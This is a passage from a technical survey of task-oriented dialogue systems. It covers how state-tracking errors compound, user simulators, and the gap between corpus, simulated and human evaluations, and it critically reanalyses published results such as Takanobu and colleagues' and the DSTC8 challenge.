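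A corpus-based test shows part of this chain. Kim and colleagues ran SOM-DST on MultiWOZ 2.1 twice, giving it its own previous state in one run and the correct previous state in the other. Joint goal accuracy was 53.01% with its own state and 81.00% with the correct one, so inherited mistakes made the error rate about 2.5 times as high. If the tracker had a 19% chance of a new mistake at every turn and never recovered from one, its average accuracy over seven turns (roughly the length of these dialogues) would be about 47%. The actual 53.01% is not much higher, which suggests that most mistakes last for a long time.

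Some mistakes disappear by luck. In a MultiWOZ dialogue reproduced in *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022), a tracker had the restaurant's price range wrong for two turns and got it right on the third because the recorded conversation came back to the subject.

A corpus-based test leaves out the rest of this chain. The recorded tourist never sees the expensive restaurant, so he never complains about it. A live user's complaint could cause further tracking errors, but a user who repeats "moderate" also gives the tracker another chance to get the price right. The recorded tourist repeats it only by chance. The 28-point difference therefore measures how mistakes persist in the state while the conversation stays the same. Live performance could be worse or better, depending on whether the system can use a correction.

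Developers have tried several ways to stop a tracker from carrying its mistakes into later turns. *Rethinking Dialogue State Tracking with Reasoning* (2020) trains the tracker mostly on correct previous states at first, then increasingly on the tracker's own predictions, which resembles DAgger without new conversations. In *Amendable Generation for Dialogue State Tracking*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2021) added a second pass that revises the first prediction. *MoNET* (2022) calls the tendency of a wrong value to persist "state momentum" and adds noise during training to counter it. The problem remains despite these methods, and *Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples* (2025) still sorts a tracker's errors first by whether they are new or come from an earlier turn.

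Researchers have also tried to solve the problem for dialogue policies without live conversation. In *Replicating Complex Dialogue Policy of Humans via Offline Imitation Learning*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed a training method that also learns from the turn after each action, and cited the quadratic growth of errors as the reason for it. On MultiWOZ 2.3, it predicted the clerk's next action better than plain imitation, with an average precision of 0.60 against 0.55. But every dialogue history in that test came from a human clerk, so the result does not show whether the policy would recover from its own mistakes.

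### Correcting an agent that talks for itself

In *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018), Liu, Tür and colleagues applied DAgger to a complete dialogue system. They argued that a good human agent rarely needs to recover from a bad state, so a corpus of human dialogues contains few examples of recovery. A system trained on such a corpus may make one small mistake and then more, until the task fails.

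The system booked cinema tickets. A single neural network encoded the user's message, tracked five slots (film, theatre, date, time and number of tickets) and chose a dialogue act, which a response template turned into a sentence. The training corpus had 100,000 dialogues, averaging 8.4 turns. A rule-based agent and a simulated user generated the dialogues, and people then rewrote the sentences. On 10,000 held-out dialogues from the same source, the trained system had a joint goal accuracy of 84.57%.

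The team then let the system hold its own conversations, and its accuracy fell to 50.51%. In the next stage, teaching, the user corrected any mistake in the tracked goal after each turn, and the team added the corrected dialogues to the corpus and retrained the system. After 500 such dialogues, accuracy was 67.47%. Finally, the system learned by reinforcement from feedback that takes much less work to collect, a reward of 15 for a successful booking minus 1 for each turn.

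Despite the paper's title, a simulator played the user in both the teaching and the reinforcement stages. People took part only as judges. For each version of the system, they read 100 finished dialogues with the simulator and rated every system turn from 1 to 5, with three judges per turn.

| Training | Joint goal accuracy | Mean rating per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus only, tested on the corpus | 84.57% | – |
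| Corpus only, tested in conversation | 50.51% | 3.99 |
| Corpus and 500 teaching dialogues | 67.47% | – |
| Corpus and 1,000 teaching dialogues | – | 4.38 |
| Corpus, 1,000 teaching dialogues and reinforcement | – | 4.60 |

Liu and colleagues name compounding mistakes as a likely cause of the poor task success, but the 34-point fall may also reflect unfamiliar wording. The interactive test used a wider set of sentence templates for the simulated user, many of which the system had never seen. Both the policy and the users in the decomposition therefore changed at once. A system could lose many points in this test just by failing to understand new phrasings, without any error leading to another.

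The recovery to 67.47% has the same ambiguity, because the teaching dialogues exposed the system to new user input as well as to its own mistakes. One could separate the two effects by training another copy on 500 extra dialogues that contain the new phrasings but are conducted by the original rule-based agent. If that copy improved just as much, the system's exposure to its own mistakes would have contributed little.

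Success depended on what training came before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from scratch still had a very low success rate after 10,000 simulated dialogues. Starting it straight after corpus training worked better, but the system managed only easy bookings and failed at harder ones. Adding a teaching stage between the two raised success further. Ratings rose in the same order, although the corpus-only system averaged almost 4 out of 5 despite being poor at completing bookings. Readers who judge one turn at a time can find most turns reasonable in a dialogue that fails.

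The same kind of shift can affect a learned reward model. In *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, Liu and Lane (2018) trained a second network to recognise successful restaurant dialogues and used its score as the reward. As the policy improved, it produced good dialogues that looked unlike the earlier ones, and the second network could wrongly give them low scores. Adding dialogues that simulated users had rated well to the network's examples of success improved the final success rate, even when users gave such feedback only 10% or 20% of the time. Liu and Lane also noted that it was unknown how well the performance of systems trained offline on fixed corpora carried over to live users. Tests of complete systems in 2020 began to measure this.

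### A bound for the policy and a bound for the simulator

A simulator that differs from real users brings back the problem it is supposed to solve. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, put this into the same mathematical form as the policy's own mistakes. They compared a learned policy with the policy that produced the recorded dialogues. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the average difference between the two policies' choices at turn $i$ on recorded histories, and the reward per turn is at most $R_{\max}$ in size, then over $H$ turns

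$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{data}})|\le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $J$ now stands for total reward. The proof tracks how far the two sets of histories have drifted apart. Each turn adds at most $\varepsilon_i$ to the drift, and a difference that arises early affects every later turn, which explains the weight $H-i$. With the same $\varepsilon$ at every turn, the sum is $\varepsilon H(H+1)/2$. A second theorem has the same form, with $\varepsilon_i$ replaced by the difference $\delta_i$ between the responses of the simulator and those of real users. Because an action here is a whole reply, the first theorem covers policy and wording shift together, and the second covers user shift.

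The theorems assume only a fixed maximum length and bounded rewards. Wang and colleagues write that errors "compound quadratically", but they proved only an upper limit, as Ross and Bagnell had. Their experiments gave a reward only at the end of each dialogue. This leaves one term in the sum over turns, so the same proof gives a limit that grows linearly with length.

The experiments had two tasks, tutoring a student through a maths problem and editing a document with a user. The dialogue agent was Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google, and each conversation lasted up to seven rounds. The team trained one version by reinforcement learning on fixed conversation histories. A second version learned in live conversation with a simulator, which was a prompted Qwen2.5-7B language model. A third learned in live conversation with the same simulator after the team had fine-tuned it on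 example dialogues to make it less likely to accept wrong answers. The test had 200 problems per task, and the team repeated it three times.

| Training | Maths accuracy | Editing (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Fixed histories | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Conversation with the prompted simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Conversation with the fine-tuned simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

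In maths, both interactive versions beat training on fixed histories, though the prompted simulator's margin of 4.3 points is not much larger than the variation between runs. In editing, training with the prompted simulator left the agent worse than no training. This contradicts the paper's statement that interactive training consistently outperforms fixed histories, but it fits the second theorem, since the harm from a poor simulator can outweigh the benefit of interaction. The fine-tuned simulator removed the harm, but its lead over fixed histories in editing, 0.8 BLEU, is small enough to be noise.

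The fine-tuned simulator learned from example dialogues in which a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user, although the paper describes the simulator as aligned with human behaviour. The same model played the user in the final test and judged the maths answers, so the simulator had learned to imitate the user on which the agents would be tested. The results support the narrower conclusion that an agent does better when its training user resembles its test user. They don't show how closely either user resembles a person, which researchers studied separately by comparing simulated users with real ones.

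## 2020: complete systems tested with simulated and human users

In 2020, researchers began to measure how well scores on recorded dialogues carry over to live conversation. Takanobu and colleagues tested 16 complete systems with a simulated user and five of them with people. The eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge, a successor to the tracking challenges, also scored its entries with both simulated users and people. Both used an agenda-based simulator.

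### A stack of things to say

The design dates from 2007, when a Cambridge team needed to train a dialogue policy but had no dialogues to train it on. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, by Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, describes a simulated user with a goal and an agenda. The goal might be to get the name, address and phone number of a central bar that serves beer. The agenda is a stack of the dialogue acts the user still has to produce, and the program adds and removes acts only at the top. At the start, each constraint in the goal becomes an inform act, each request becomes a request act, and a goodbye goes at the bottom.

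At each turn, the simulator removes a random, usually small number of acts from the top of the stack and says them. This number determines how much the user volunteers. The simulator then adds new acts in response to the system's reply. In the team's example, the user asks for a bar serving beer, but the system mishears this as a request for a wine bar and asks about the price range. The simulator puts an answer about price on the stack and a correction on top of it, then says only the correction on the next turn. When the system checks that the user wants beer, the user confirms this and adds that the bar should be cheap and central. The original goal did not include price, so the simulator added it as a constraint when the system asked.

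If the system's reply has $M$ items $a_1,\dots,a_M$ and the user's goal is $G$, the probability of adding the acts $b_1,\dots,b_M$ is

$$P(b_1,\dots,b_M\mid a_1,\dots,a_M,G)=\prod_{i=1}^{M}P(b_i\mid a_i,G).$$

Each item independently triggers one addition, which may be empty. A designer can therefore write the reactions by hand, such as making a correction likely whenever the system states a value that contradicts the goal. A clean-up step removes duplicates, as well as requests the system has already answered.

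Schatzmann and colleagues trained a policy on dialogues with a simulated user whose probabilities they set by hand, then tested it with 40 people. It recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 dialogues (90.6%), despite a word error rate of almost 30%. Every task had a solution and involved a single venue. The simulator was good enough to train a usable policy, but the test didn't show that scores with simulated users would predict scores with people.

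*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) argues that the method is not rule-based, as it is commonly described, because the reactions are probabilistic. In practice, though, people write most of the behaviour. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) reports that even a simple restaurant task has many corner cases to handle, although the designer doesn't need to collect thousands of annotated dialogues. The stack is still in use, and in *ARGUS* (2026) a language model operates it.

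The 2007 simulator exchanged dialogue acts with the system, not sentences. The version Takanobu and colleagues used, from the open-source platform ConvLab, adds two modules. A neural parser called MILU turns the system's sentence into acts, the hand-written rules update the stack, and the other added module retrieves a suitable sentence for the user's turn. The parser also affects the score, because the program calculates success from the acts that enter and leave the rules. If the system gives the right phone number but the parser misses it, the simulator records no answer, and the dialogue can be counted as a failure.

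### Sixteen systems and the same thousand goals

Takanobu and colleagues built four pipelines of separate components, ten systems that merged some of the components, and two end-to-end models. They tested all 16 on the same 1,000 goals with a 20-turn limit. The best system was a pipeline in which only the language understanding was learned. It parsed the user's message with BERT, a pre-trained language model from Google. The other components were a rule-based tracker, a hand-written policy and sentences retrieved from the corpus. This system completed 80.9% of the tasks in an average of 6.8 turns. Replacing the hand-written policy with one learned by reinforcement learning lowered the success rate to 54.1%.

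Five of the models also had a success rate on recorded MultiWOZ dialogues. Two of them, TSCP and DAMD, are end-to-end models. The other three are word-level policies, which used the output of the BERT parser and the rule-based tracker in the simulated test.

| Model | State in the corpus test | State in the simulated test | Corpus success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSCP | own prediction | own prediction | 45.3% | 11.8% |
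| DAMD | own prediction | own prediction | 60.4% | 48.5% |
| MDRG | correct labels | predicted | 61.0% | 19.2% |
| HDSA | correct labels | predicted | 68.9% | 34.3% |
| LaRL | correct labels | predicted | 79.2% | 47.7% |

Every model scored lower with the simulator than on the corpus, by 12 to 42 points. The drop cannot all be attributed to distribution shift, because the two columns measure success differently and the two tests use different goals. The corpus score pools a model's replies to recorded histories, so the model can be credited with success in a conversation that never took place.

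The three word-level policies also no longer had the correct state. The paper that introduced DAMD, *Task-Oriented Dialog Systems that Consider Multiple Appropriate Responses under the Same Context* (2019), reports that on the same recorded dialogues, DAMD had a success rate of 77.9% with the correct state and 60.4% with the state it predicted itself. A loss of that size, 17.5 points, would account for about half of the fall for HDSA and LaRL, without any change in the conversation. *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2020) draws a similar conclusion from corpus results alone. Its end-to-end model, SimpleTOD, was the best model when it had to predict everything itself, but not in the tests that supplied some correct answers.

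DAMD's 12-point fall may not be due to the change to live conversation at all. Nekvinda and Dušek trained their own copy of DAMD and obtained 47.6% on recorded dialogues, almost the same as DAMD's 48.5% with the simulator, although the match could be a coincidence because the definitions differ.

TSCP's fall is harder to explain by scoring, since the model used its own state in both tests. Takanobu and colleagues attribute the fall to TSCP copying values from the conversation into its state without recording which domain or slot they belong to. It therefore could not search the database selectively, and the venues it offered met the user's constraints only 13.7% of the time. A live conversation exposes this design weakness, which would probably harm the model with any user.

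### Accurate trackers in unsuccessful systems

Differences in how success is defined matter less when comparing trackers within the same simulated test. Takanobu and colleagues connected four word-level trackers to the same hand-written policy and also connected two of them to LaRL.

| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy on the corpus | Simulated success with the hand-written policy | Simulated success with LaRL |
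|---|---|---|---|
| COMER | 48.79% | 17.3% | – |
| TRADE | 48.62% | 22.4% | 30.8% |
| SUMBT | 46.65% | 27.8% | 40.4% |
| MDBT | 15.57% | 18.8% | – |

TRADE was about two points more accurate than SUMBT on the corpus, but the system with SUMBT had a task success rate 5.4 points higher. With 1,000 dialogues per system, that difference is unlikely to be chance, and SUMBT's lead was even larger with LaRL. COMER had the highest joint goal accuracy but the lowest success rate. MDBT got the full state right only a third as often as COMER but did about as well in conversation.

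Takanobu and colleagues suggest that noisy state labels may explain the reversal, since a tracker that learns the annotators' habits gains accuracy without becoming more useful. Joint goal accuracy also weights every slot equally. An error that leads the system to the wrong hotel is worse for the user than one that doesn't affect the search, but both make the state wrong. The experiment does not separate these explanations from distribution shift. One way to do so would have been to measure tracking accuracy inside the simulated conversations.

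All four trackers did far worse with the hand-written policy than the BERT parser and rule-based tracker, which together had a success rate of 80.9%. This is because a parser that outputs dialogue acts passes on the user's intent as well as the slots, whereas a word-level tracker trained on MultiWOZ outputs only the slot values the user has specified. Those values don't change when the user asks for a hotel's postcode or wants to confirm the time of a booking, so a policy that receives only the state can't tell that the user asked a question.

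In one simulated dialogue, the user asked the SUMBT system for a hotel's postcode three times. The system first thanked the user, then said it was glad to have helped, and finally wished the user a good day. It had also missed the price range. The system with the BERT parser gave the postcode when asked.

This is a design fault in the connection between two components, so better training data or a more accurate tracker would not fix it. Running the assembled system on recorded dialogues, without a live user, would reveal that it ignores questions, but scoring the tracker alone would not. When Takanobu and colleagues compared component scores with simulator results, they changed two things at once, because they assembled the components and also let the user react. The low scores of these four systems are mainly evidence of the effect of assembling the components.

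Word-level policies can avoid the fault because they read the user's message directly as well as the state. Takanobu and colleagues point to SUMBT's improvement from 27.8% with the hand-written policy to 40.4% with LaRL. But SUMBT with HDSA, which also reads the message, reached only 13.7%, so reading the message was not enough by itself.

### Longer tasks

In a further test, the team sampled 100 goals with one domain, 100 with two and 100 with three. As the number of domains rose, the best pipeline's success rate fell from 87% to 78% to 69%, and DAMD's fell from 65% to 34% to 12%. If each domain were an independent task with the same chance of success, the pipeline would complete 76% of two-domain goals and 66% of three-domain goals, close to its actual results. DAMD would complete 42% and 27%, well above the 34% and 12% it achieved.

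DAMD's problems therefore seem to build on each other as the conversation gets longer, which is consistent with the theory of compounding errors. The 20-turn limit is another possible cause of the failures. DAMD's three-domain dialogues averaged 18.6 turns, so many must have approached or reached the limit. LaRL, with the BERT parser, completed none of its three-domain goals and averaged 19.3 turns, although about half of the venues it offered were suitable. Some of these conversations might have succeeded if a patient user could have continued past the limit.

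The number of slots predicted difficulty poorly. The best pipeline completed only 63% of attraction tasks, which have three informable slots, but 98% of restaurant tasks, which have seven, and all train tasks, which have six. Takanobu and colleagues suspect that the attraction results suffered from a shortage of training examples and gaps in the database, where price information is sometimes missing.

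### One hundred people per system

For the human test, Takanobu and colleagues chose five of the better systems, of different kinds, and hired 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to talk to each one and judge whether the task had succeeded. The last column gives the correlation between simulated and human results for each system.

| System | Simulated success | Human success | Correlation |
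|---|---|---|---|
| BERT parser, rules, retrieved sentences | 80.9% | 62% | 0.57 |
| SUMBT, hand-written policy | 27.8% | 27% | 0.72 |
| BERT parser, rule-based tracker, LaRL | 47.7% | 23% | 0.53 |
| SUMBT, LaRL | 40.4% | 14% | 0.46 |
| DAMD | 48.5% | 23% | 0.55 |

Four of the five systems lost between 19 and 26 points, which was at least half of the success rate for the three with learned policies. SUMBT with the hand-written policy seems to have lost nothing, but with 100 dialogues the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so a moderate loss is possible. With the same margin, the human results of 27%, 23% and 23% are too close to rank.

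Takanobu and colleagues attribute the losses to the limited variety of the corpus. Both the systems and the simulator's language modules learned from MultiWOZ, so the simulated user's sentences resemble the training data more than a real person's do. In one dialogue, a worker asked the best pipeline twice, in different words, whether it had booked for seven people, and both times it answered with a reference number. The team still counts this dialogue as a success. Another worker asked the SUMBT system for a park's phone number, and it asked what time the worker wanted to leave.

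The tests differed in more than the type of user. A program judged success in the simulated test, while the workers judged it in the human test. The human test must also have counted turns differently or allowed more of them, because the SUMBT system's conversations with people averaged 20.6 turns, which is over the simulated test's limit.

The team describes the correlations as moderate. Each one measures whether simulated and human results vary together within a single system, and its square suggests that one accounts for 21% to 52% of the variation in the other. A developer choosing between systems needs to know whether the simulator ranks them correctly, which these correlations don't measure. Across the five success rates in the table, the correlation is 0.84, but this depends almost entirely on the best pipeline. Without it, the correlation among the other four is −0.30. Four systems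 are too few to show that the simulator misorders close competitors, but they give no evidence that it orders them correctly.

Takanobu and colleagues concluded that simulated evaluation "remarkably overestimates" performance with people but is still a valid alternative to costly human tests, especially early in development. Their results support using a simulator to identify systems that ignore questions or never offer a suitable venue, but provide much less support for using one to choose between DAMD and LaRL.

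### The eighth challenge

The eighth challenge gave the simulator more systems to rank. Twelve teams built complete systems for MultiWOZ tasks, and the organisers used an agenda-based simulator to filter out weak entries before the human test. *Overview of the Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (Kim, Galley and colleagues, 2021) highlights two systems and compares them with the baseline pipeline. Workers also rated each system's understanding from 1 to 5.

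| System | Simulated success | Human success | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end model built on GPT-2 | 79.4% (fifth) | 68.3% (first) | 4.15 |
| BERT parser with rules | 88.8% (first) | 65.8% (second) | 3.54 |
| Baseline pipeline | 63.4% | 56.5% | 3.10 |

OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a language model, on a large amount of general text before the team trained it on MultiWOZ. The team's system leads in human success by only 2.5 points. This lead is uncertain because the organisers normally ran 100 conversations per system, with more where teams were close, but the difference in understanding is clearer.

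The complete results on ConvLab's *DSTC8 Track 1* page suggest that the simulator predicted human rankings better than this one reversal implies. The same five teams took the top five places in both tests, and the rank correlation across all 11 teams with human results is about 0.74. However, the change in score with human users varied widely. One team fell from 54.0% to 18.8%, while another rose from 52.2% to 54.9%. Each test also used the team's best entry in that test. The winning team's figures come from two different submissions, so its drop from 79.4% to 68.3% does not measure the loss of a single system. The BERT system was the same submission in both tests, and it lost 23 points.

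The human scores may be too high, because workers in the eighth challenge had no access to the database and so could not tell whether a phone number was correct. The organisers of the next challenge asked workers for the details the system had given them and checked these against the database. This lowered every system's success rate by between 9 and 27 points, according to *Multi-Domain Task Completion Dialog Challenge II at DSTC9* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). The baseline for that round fell from 82.4% to 56.8%. Li and colleagues attribute the workers' lack of access to the original design of ConvLab's human evaluation tools. Takanobu and colleagues used the same platform, so their 62% for the best pipeline may also be too high.

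The simulator in the eighth challenge was also lenient. It checked that the system had filled in every requested detail and made the bookings, but not that the details were correct.

### Pipelines and end-to-end models

Takanobu and colleagues concluded that rule-based pipelines generally outperformed merged and end-to-end models. The best pipeline led DAMD by 32 points with the simulator and 39 with people, so the simulator's own rules cannot have produced the lead. The researchers attribute the pipelines' advantage to detailed supervision from dialogue acts, which specify for each component what the user wants and what the system should do. DAMD also predicts dialogue acts as an intermediate step, which may be why it did so much better than TSCP.

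But the comparison was already going out of date, because both end-to-end models in the study used older recurrent networks with no pre-training on general text. The GPT-2 system that won the eighth challenge also generated the dialogue state and the act before each reply, so it kept the steps of a pipeline within one model. Nine of the 11 ranked teams in that round used separate components. In the next round, eight of ten used end-to-end models with pre-training, and such models took the first three places in the human evaluation.

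Gao and colleagues reported a still higher result in September 2020 for SOLOIST, a GPT-2 model with additional training on dialogues from many sources. In the human set-up of the eighth challenge, its success rate was 91.7%, 23 points above the winner's. On recorded MultiWOZ dialogues, SOLOIST had scored 72.9% and SimpleTOD, another GPT-2 model, 70.1%, a difference of 2.8 points. Gao and colleagues attribute the larger lead with human users to the workers' more varied language, which the extra dialogues had prepared SOLOIST to handle. The two leads are not directly comparable, though, because the winner and SimpleTOD are different systems and SOLOIST did not compete in the original round.

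If the explanation is right, a corpus test can understate the value of broad training because its users all write like the people in the training data. Gao and colleagues recommended using corpus-based evaluation to check daily progress and testing systems in conversations with people before deployment.

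## 2018 onward: what new response templates do to state tracking

Both a system's wording and its users' wording can change. A company might rewrite its response templates to sound friendlier, or replace them with a neural generator, while its dialogue policy keeps choosing the same acts. Whether this harms the state tracker depends partly on the tracker's input.

### From dialogue acts to sentences

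In the cinema-booking system that Liu and colleagues built in 2018, the tracker received the user's message and an encoding of the system's last dialogue act, but not the wording of the system's response. New response templates would therefore not have changed the system's part of that input. The organisers of the 2013 tracking challenge had protected act-based trackers in the same way, by converting each system's output to dialogue acts.

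Word-level trackers such as TRADE don't have this protection, because the system's sentences are part of their input. *CoCo* (2020), a test that alters user turns, defines a tracker's input at turn $t$ as

$$X_t=\{(U_1^{\text{sys}},U_1^{\text{usr}}),\dots,(U_t^{\text{sys}},U_t^{\text{usr}})\},$$

where $U^{\text{sys}}$ and $U^{\text{usr}}$ are the system's and the user's sentences. A template that the system uses at the second turn is therefore still part of the input at the eighth.

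Some parsers in pipelines also use the dialogue history. *CrossWOZ* (2020), which presents a Chinese corpus of 6,012 travel dialogues, tested a BERT parser with and without the last three utterances as context. The parser's F1 score for dialogue acts was 95.5 with them and 91.9 without. The difference was larger (82.3 against 68.4) for requests that refer back to an earlier choice, such as a hotel near an attraction already discussed. A model that gains this much from context may lose some of the gain when the wording of the context changes, but this experiment did not test that.

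New wording can also change what users say. *Natural Language Generation as Planning under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a simulated user who may choose an item, add a constraint or give up, depending on how many attributes the system has just presented. The designers could not learn directly from their recorded data, because that would have required interactive dialogues. Any corpus has the same limitation, since it contains only people's answers to the old templates. In the decomposition into policy, wording and user shift, these new answers count as wording shift.

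In a simulated test, the simulator's parser may also fail on an unfamiliar sentence, which lowers the score even if a person would have understood it.

### One act, three templates

Suppose the policy chooses request(area) because the system needs to know where the user wants to eat. The old template is an open question. A designer then tries a yes-or-no question and a list of options.

| Template | Likely reply | Correct value for area | Plausible tracking error |
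|---|---|---|---|
| "What part of town would you like?" | "The centre, please." | centre | – |
| "Do you have a part of town in mind?" | "Yes." | none (still unknown) | the tracker fills in "centre", a common value |
| "Do you have a part of town in mind?" | "Not really." | don't care | the tracker leaves the slot empty, so the system asks again |
| "Would you like the centre, the north or the south?" | "The second one." | north | the tracker leaves the slot empty or picks "centre" |

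After the open question, the user's message contains the value, so a tracker can succeed by looking for the name of an area. The other replies can't be interpreted without the system's sentence, and how well a tracker handles them depends on its training data. MultiWOZ contains sentences from many clerks, so it probably includes questions of all three kinds, while the logs of a system that has used only one template per act would not.

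The tracker's design matters too. TRADE can copy a value from any part of the conversation, including the system's list of options. SGP-DST, a tracker with four sub-models, fills free-form slots by selecting words from the user's message. If the user chooses "north" from the list by saying "the second one", that sub-model cannot supply the value, and the system has to get it from another sub-model.

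Inserting the new templates into a recorded corpus and rerunning the tracker would test only how it handles unfamiliar system sentences. The recorded user would still say "The centre, please" after every version of the question, so the test would miss the harm from replies such as "Yes" and "The second one", which may be the larger part of the total harm.

### Few direct measurements

The ideal experiment would keep the tracker, the policy and the users the same, change only the templates, and compare joint goal accuracy before and after. No one seems to have published such an experiment, either for the neural trackers of 2019 and 2020 or for trackers that use large language models.

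Research on robustness has mostly concerned the user's wording rather than the system's. Jacqmin and colleagues define robustness as interpreting different formulations of a user's request consistently. *Interpretable and Robust Dialogue State Tracking via Natural Language Summarization with LLMs* (2025) tests a language-model tracker by replacing 10% or 20% of the words in each user message with random tokens, and leaves the system's sentences unchanged. In their interactive test, Liu and colleagues introduced new templates only for the simulated user, so the drop in accuracy they measured doesn't show the effect of changing the system's wording.

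Nobody can yet say how many points of joint goal accuracy a tracker loses when the response templates change. Language models have learned from far more varied text than TRADE did, which is a reason to expect a smaller loss. Researchers could measure part of the loss with little effort. MultiWOZ labels the clerk's dialogue acts, so a program could replace each clerk's sentence in the test set with a template for the same acts and score any tracker again. Researchers would need live conversations to find out how users answer the new templates.

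### Higher BLEU and fewer completed tasks

The closest evidence on response wording comes from tests of complete systems, which measured task success instead of tracking accuracy. Takanobu and colleagues' best pipeline retrieved a sentence from the corpus for each set of dialogue acts. They replaced the retrieval with SC-LSTM, a recurrent neural network that generates the sentence, and kept the same parser, tracker and policy. SC-LSTM had the higher BLEU score, 51.6 against 33.1, but success with the simulated user fell from 80.9% to 43.0%. The average dialogue grew from 6.8 to 13.4 turns, and the share of offers that met the user's constraints fell from 90.5% to 51.4%.

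Other researchers have repeated the swap. Tsinghua University's conversational AI group (thu-coai) published one set of results with its *ConvLab-2* toolkit. The results in *Post-processing Networks* (2022) are averages over five runs of 1,000 dialogues.

| Study | Parser in the simulator | Success with templates or retrieval | Success with SC-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takanobu and colleagues | MILU | 80.9% | 43.0% |
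| thu-coai | BERT | 81.3% | 40.2% |
| *Post-processing Networks* | BERT | 84.1% | 38.3% |
| *CrossWOZ* (share of dialogues finished) | BERT | 23.6% | 19.7% |

The three MultiWOZ results are not independent, because they all come from the same family of software. *CrossWOZ* counts a dialogue as finished even if the system gave wrong information, and it seems to have changed the generator for the simulated user as well as for the system. The fall in *CrossWOZ* was much smaller, about a sixth compared with about half for MultiWOZ, which suggests that the damage depends heavily on the rest of the system.

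BLEU went up because SC-LSTM produces common sentence patterns, which overlap with many of the human reference sentences, while retrieval returns a sentence written for a different conversation. In an example from *CrossWOZ*, SC-LSTM recommends a restaurant and states the price. One of the retrieved sentences says the dish "doesn't cost so much", which made sense only in the original dialogue. BLEU penalises such remarks, but the user can still find the restaurant's name and price.

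It is harder to establish why success fell so far. Takanobu and colleagues suspect missing and superfluous values in the responses. SC-LSTM's slot error rate, which counts both, was 3.10% on the corpus. If a dialogue conveys 14 values and any single error makes it fail, success would fall from 80.9% to about 52%. With 20 values it would fall to about 43%, which is what happened. But most errors should not make a dialogue fail, because the user can ask again. The exception is when the generator makes the same omission every time it receives the same act. The error rate may also have been higher in live use, because SC-LSTM learned from the acts of human clerks, and a hand-written policy may combine acts in ways that clerks rarely did.

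The dialogue lengths are consistent with a repeated failure. In the tests by number of domains, success on two-domain tasks fell from 78% with retrieved sentences to 14% with SC-LSTM, and the average length reached 17.2 turns. Most of the failures were probably dialogues that reached the 20-turn limit. A simulated user that keeps asking for a postcode would produce this pattern whether the system omitted the postcode or the simulator's parser missed it.

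*CrossWOZ* suggests that the parser may be the cause because it does better on sentences retrieved from its own training data. On MultiWOZ, replacing MILU with BERT in the simulator did not help, but this is weak evidence against that explanation, because both models were trained on the same clerks' sentences. A stronger reason for doubt is that the retrieved sentences may actually be hand-written templates. *Post-processing Networks* describes the alternative to SC-LSTM in ConvLab-2 as hand-written templates, and thu-coai reports a BLEU score of 33.1 for it, identical to the score of the retrieved sentences in the 2020 study. If these are the same component, familiarity with the training sentences explains less of the difference.

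Ohashi and Higashinaka (2022), in *Adaptive Natural Language Generation for Task-oriented Dialogue via Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well parsers recover the acts behind generated sentences. They gave each generator the clerks' acts from 7,372 test turns, passed its sentences to a parser and compared the parser's output with the original acts. For SC-LSTM, the F1 score was 78.6 with MILU and 77.7 with BERT. On human sentences from both speakers, thu-coai reports 81.9 and 84.0 for the same two kinds of parser. The comparison is rough because the parsers were trained differently, but a gap of three to six points looks too small to halve the success rate. But an average can hide a total failure on one important act, such as giving a booking reference.

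The system's own parser could also be at fault, because it takes in the dialogue history, which now includes SC-LSTM's sentences. An experiment in *Post-processing Networks* makes it less likely that the parser is the main cause. The experiment adds small networks that correct the outputs of the parser, tracker and policy, and trains them by reinforcement learning to increase task success. The corrections raised success from 43.3% to 66.1% in a system with templates and a weak learned policy, but only from 38.3% to 44.2% in the SC-LSTM system. If the system's parser had caused most of the loss, correcting its output should have recovered more. The problem seems to lie mainly in the generated sentences or in the simulator's handling of them, and the published figures do not separate the two.

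Researchers could separate the causes by giving the simulator the system's true dialogue acts while still adding SC-LSTM's sentences to the system's own history. Any remaining loss would come from the system's parser. A program could then check each sentence for the values it should contain, to distinguish omissions from complete sentences that were hard to parse. Testing with human users would also help, since they can understand an odd sentence but cannot recover a missing phone number. Takanobu and colleagues did not include the SC-LSTM pipeline among the five systems they tested with people.

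Whichever cause contributed most, the 38-point fall is a poor estimate of the effect of rewriting a template. SC-LSTM changed the wording and sometimes the content, whereas a designer rewriting a template can make sure to keep every value.

### Reworded schemas

*SGD-X* (Lee, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) measured joint goal accuracy after changing only the wording of a different part of the tracker's input, the *schema*. A schema lists a service's slots and intents, with a short description of each in ordinary language, and some trackers use it to work with services they have never seen, such as a new payment app. In the standard corpus for such trackers, a few people wrote all the schemas in one style. Every description of a yes-or-no slot began with "Boolean flag" or "Whether". Even in the test set's supposedly unseen services, 65% of slot names also occurred in the training schemas.

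The team had more than 400 crowdworkers write new names and descriptions for the 45 schemas. To keep workers from copying the original style, the team usually showed them only the description when they were writing a name, and only the name when they were writing a description. This produced five new versions of each schema, ordered from most to least similar to the original. The dialogues stayed the same. Lee and colleagues then tested SGP-DST, which uses BERT, and T5DST, which uses Google's pre-trained model T5.

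| Tracker and training | Original schemas | Average over five rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| SGP-DST, original schemas | 60.5% | 49.9% |
| SGP-DST, with machine paraphrases | – | 54.1% |
| SGP-DST, with human paraphrases | – | 66.2% |
| T5DST, original schemas | 72.6% | 64.0% |
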